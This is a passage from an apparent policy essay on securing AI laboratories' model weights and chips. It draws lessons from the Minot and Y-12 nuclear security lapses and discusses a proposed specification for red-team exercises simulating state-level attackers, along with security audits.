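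### Do the nuclear cases apply to AI laboratories?

Neither case shows how likely a theft of weights or chips is. Nobody was attacking Minot, and the Y-12 trespassers came to deface a building and surrendered when an officer arrived. They never got inside, so the break-in doesn't show whether the building's own protections would have stopped a thief. Both cases are also well known because something went wrong, so they are a poor guide to how often layered security fails. But Minot wasn't an isolated lapse. Spencer, Ludin and Nelson assess it together with a mistaken shipment of classified missile components in *The Unauthorized Movement of Nuclear Weapons*.

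The lesson of the 2007 Minot nuclear weapons incident applies best to chips in transit. A freight worker who copies a serial number from the paperwork instead of reading it off the hardware makes the same mistake as a crew that trusts the work order instead of inspecting the weapons. A second worker who copies the same paperwork adds no protection.

Boredom doesn't affect digital layers, and a laboratory can test an egress limit every night without staff present. But people still have to read the alerts, approve transfers and repair broken equipment, and all three tasks went wrong in some form at the nuclear sites. Security staff who receive hundreds of false alerts a day will probably start ignoring some real ones.

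### Who tests the laboratories?

Outside companies already test the security of AI laboratories. Gekker and colleagues say that commercial red teams, which simulate attackers, can generally be hired to simulate OC3 attackers and some OC4 attackers, though they are often expensive. No commercial service can fully simulate OC5 attackers. Gekker and colleagues add that clients frequently give red teams too few resources, restrict what they may attack, or have no way to ensure that the problems found are fixed.

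A statement that a laboratory "passed" a security test is almost meaningless unless the laboratory also discloses where the testers started, what they weren't allowed to try, how long they had, whether any layer was already missing, and whether they reached the weights. It has good reason to keep the testers' route secret, because that would help the next attacker, but it could publish the rest. The inquiry into Y-12 similarly named the layers that failed and gave further details only to management.

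Published research is more open but narrower. Rinberg and colleagues tested their verifier assuming that an attacker had already taken over the server that answers users. Chuang and colleagues assumed a compromised operating system when they attacked confidential computing. In effect, both teams removed one layer and tested another. Neither tested a laboratory's working defences, so their results can't show whether its guards, key broker or security staff would have stopped the attack.

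There is also no agreed procedure for auditing an AI company's security. Gekker and colleagues want auditors to check a company's practices as well as its documents, and want to stop firms from auditing clients they also advise. They also propose research on whether different auditors reach the same verdict, and whether companies that score well later have fewer incidents. Until someone does that research, a good score is weak evidence of good security.

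### A specification for simulating a state

Experts in Gekker and colleagues' study ranked specifications for top-tier red-teaming second for cost-effectiveness among possible AI security projects. Irregular, which employs some of the study's authors, sells such tests, but the case for a specification doesn't depend on the ranking alone, because without one a laboratory can hire two people for a week and claim to have tested its defences against a state.

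The proposal would set requirements for exercises simulating each class of attacker, from OC3 to OC5. These would cover the attacking team's size and expertise, the exercise's length and budget, and the permitted tactics, including malware, manipulation of staff and physical intrusion. Some exercises would take place without the security team's knowledge, because defenders who expect an attack may behave differently.

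A red team can't spend $1 billion or wait years for a chance to recruit an insider. Gekker and colleagues would compensate by giving it some of what a state might obtain:

- an employee's login
- network access like that from an unknown software flaw
- entry to the building
- full knowledge of how the system works

Giving the test team starting access, such as an employee's login, is close to removing layers and makes the test much cheaper. But if the team reaches the weights from that login, the result doesn't show how hard the login would be to get. If the team fails, a state attacker with better tools might still succeed. The laboratory therefore has to combine the result with a separate estimate of how likely an attacker is to gain the starting access. For OC5, that estimate will rest mostly on expert judgement.

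Gekker and colleagues don't ask the team to remove one layer at a time and compare the results, though this would be fairly simple to add. The team could repeat an exercise given only the login, then only entry to the building, and then both. If having both makes success far more likely than having either alone, the laboratory has found two protections that must not fail together.

Under the proposal, the laboratory would then have to fix the flaws by a deadline, for example two weeks for an urgent flaw and four weeks for a high-priority one, and the team would test again. Retesting is important because repairs can fail, and a camera at Y-12 failed again within days of being fixed. The laboratory would also have to address weaknesses that the team found but couldn't exploit, since a better-equipped attacker might be able to.

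Governments may have to run the tests for the most capable attackers themselves. They know more about what rival states can do, so Gekker and colleagues think government teams could produce better assessments than commercial ones. They also suggest near-continuous testing, and point to American nuclear regulators, who station at least two full-time inspectors at every operating reactor site. An inspector who is there every day is more likely to notice that a camera has been dead for six months. However, the testing team would have privileged access and a list of the laboratory's weaknesses, so its members and their computers would become targets too.

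Writing a specification costs little compared with fixing the problems that tests find. O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, asked AI researchers which areas of AI reliability and security deserved funding. Respondents rated access control, supply-chain integrity, key management for weights and confidential computing as highly important, but did not expect $10 million over two years to achieve much in any of them. Only 53 of the 515 people invited responded, and few of them rated each area, so the result is a rough guide. Still, a laboratory that commissions a serious test should budget much more for repairs than for the test.
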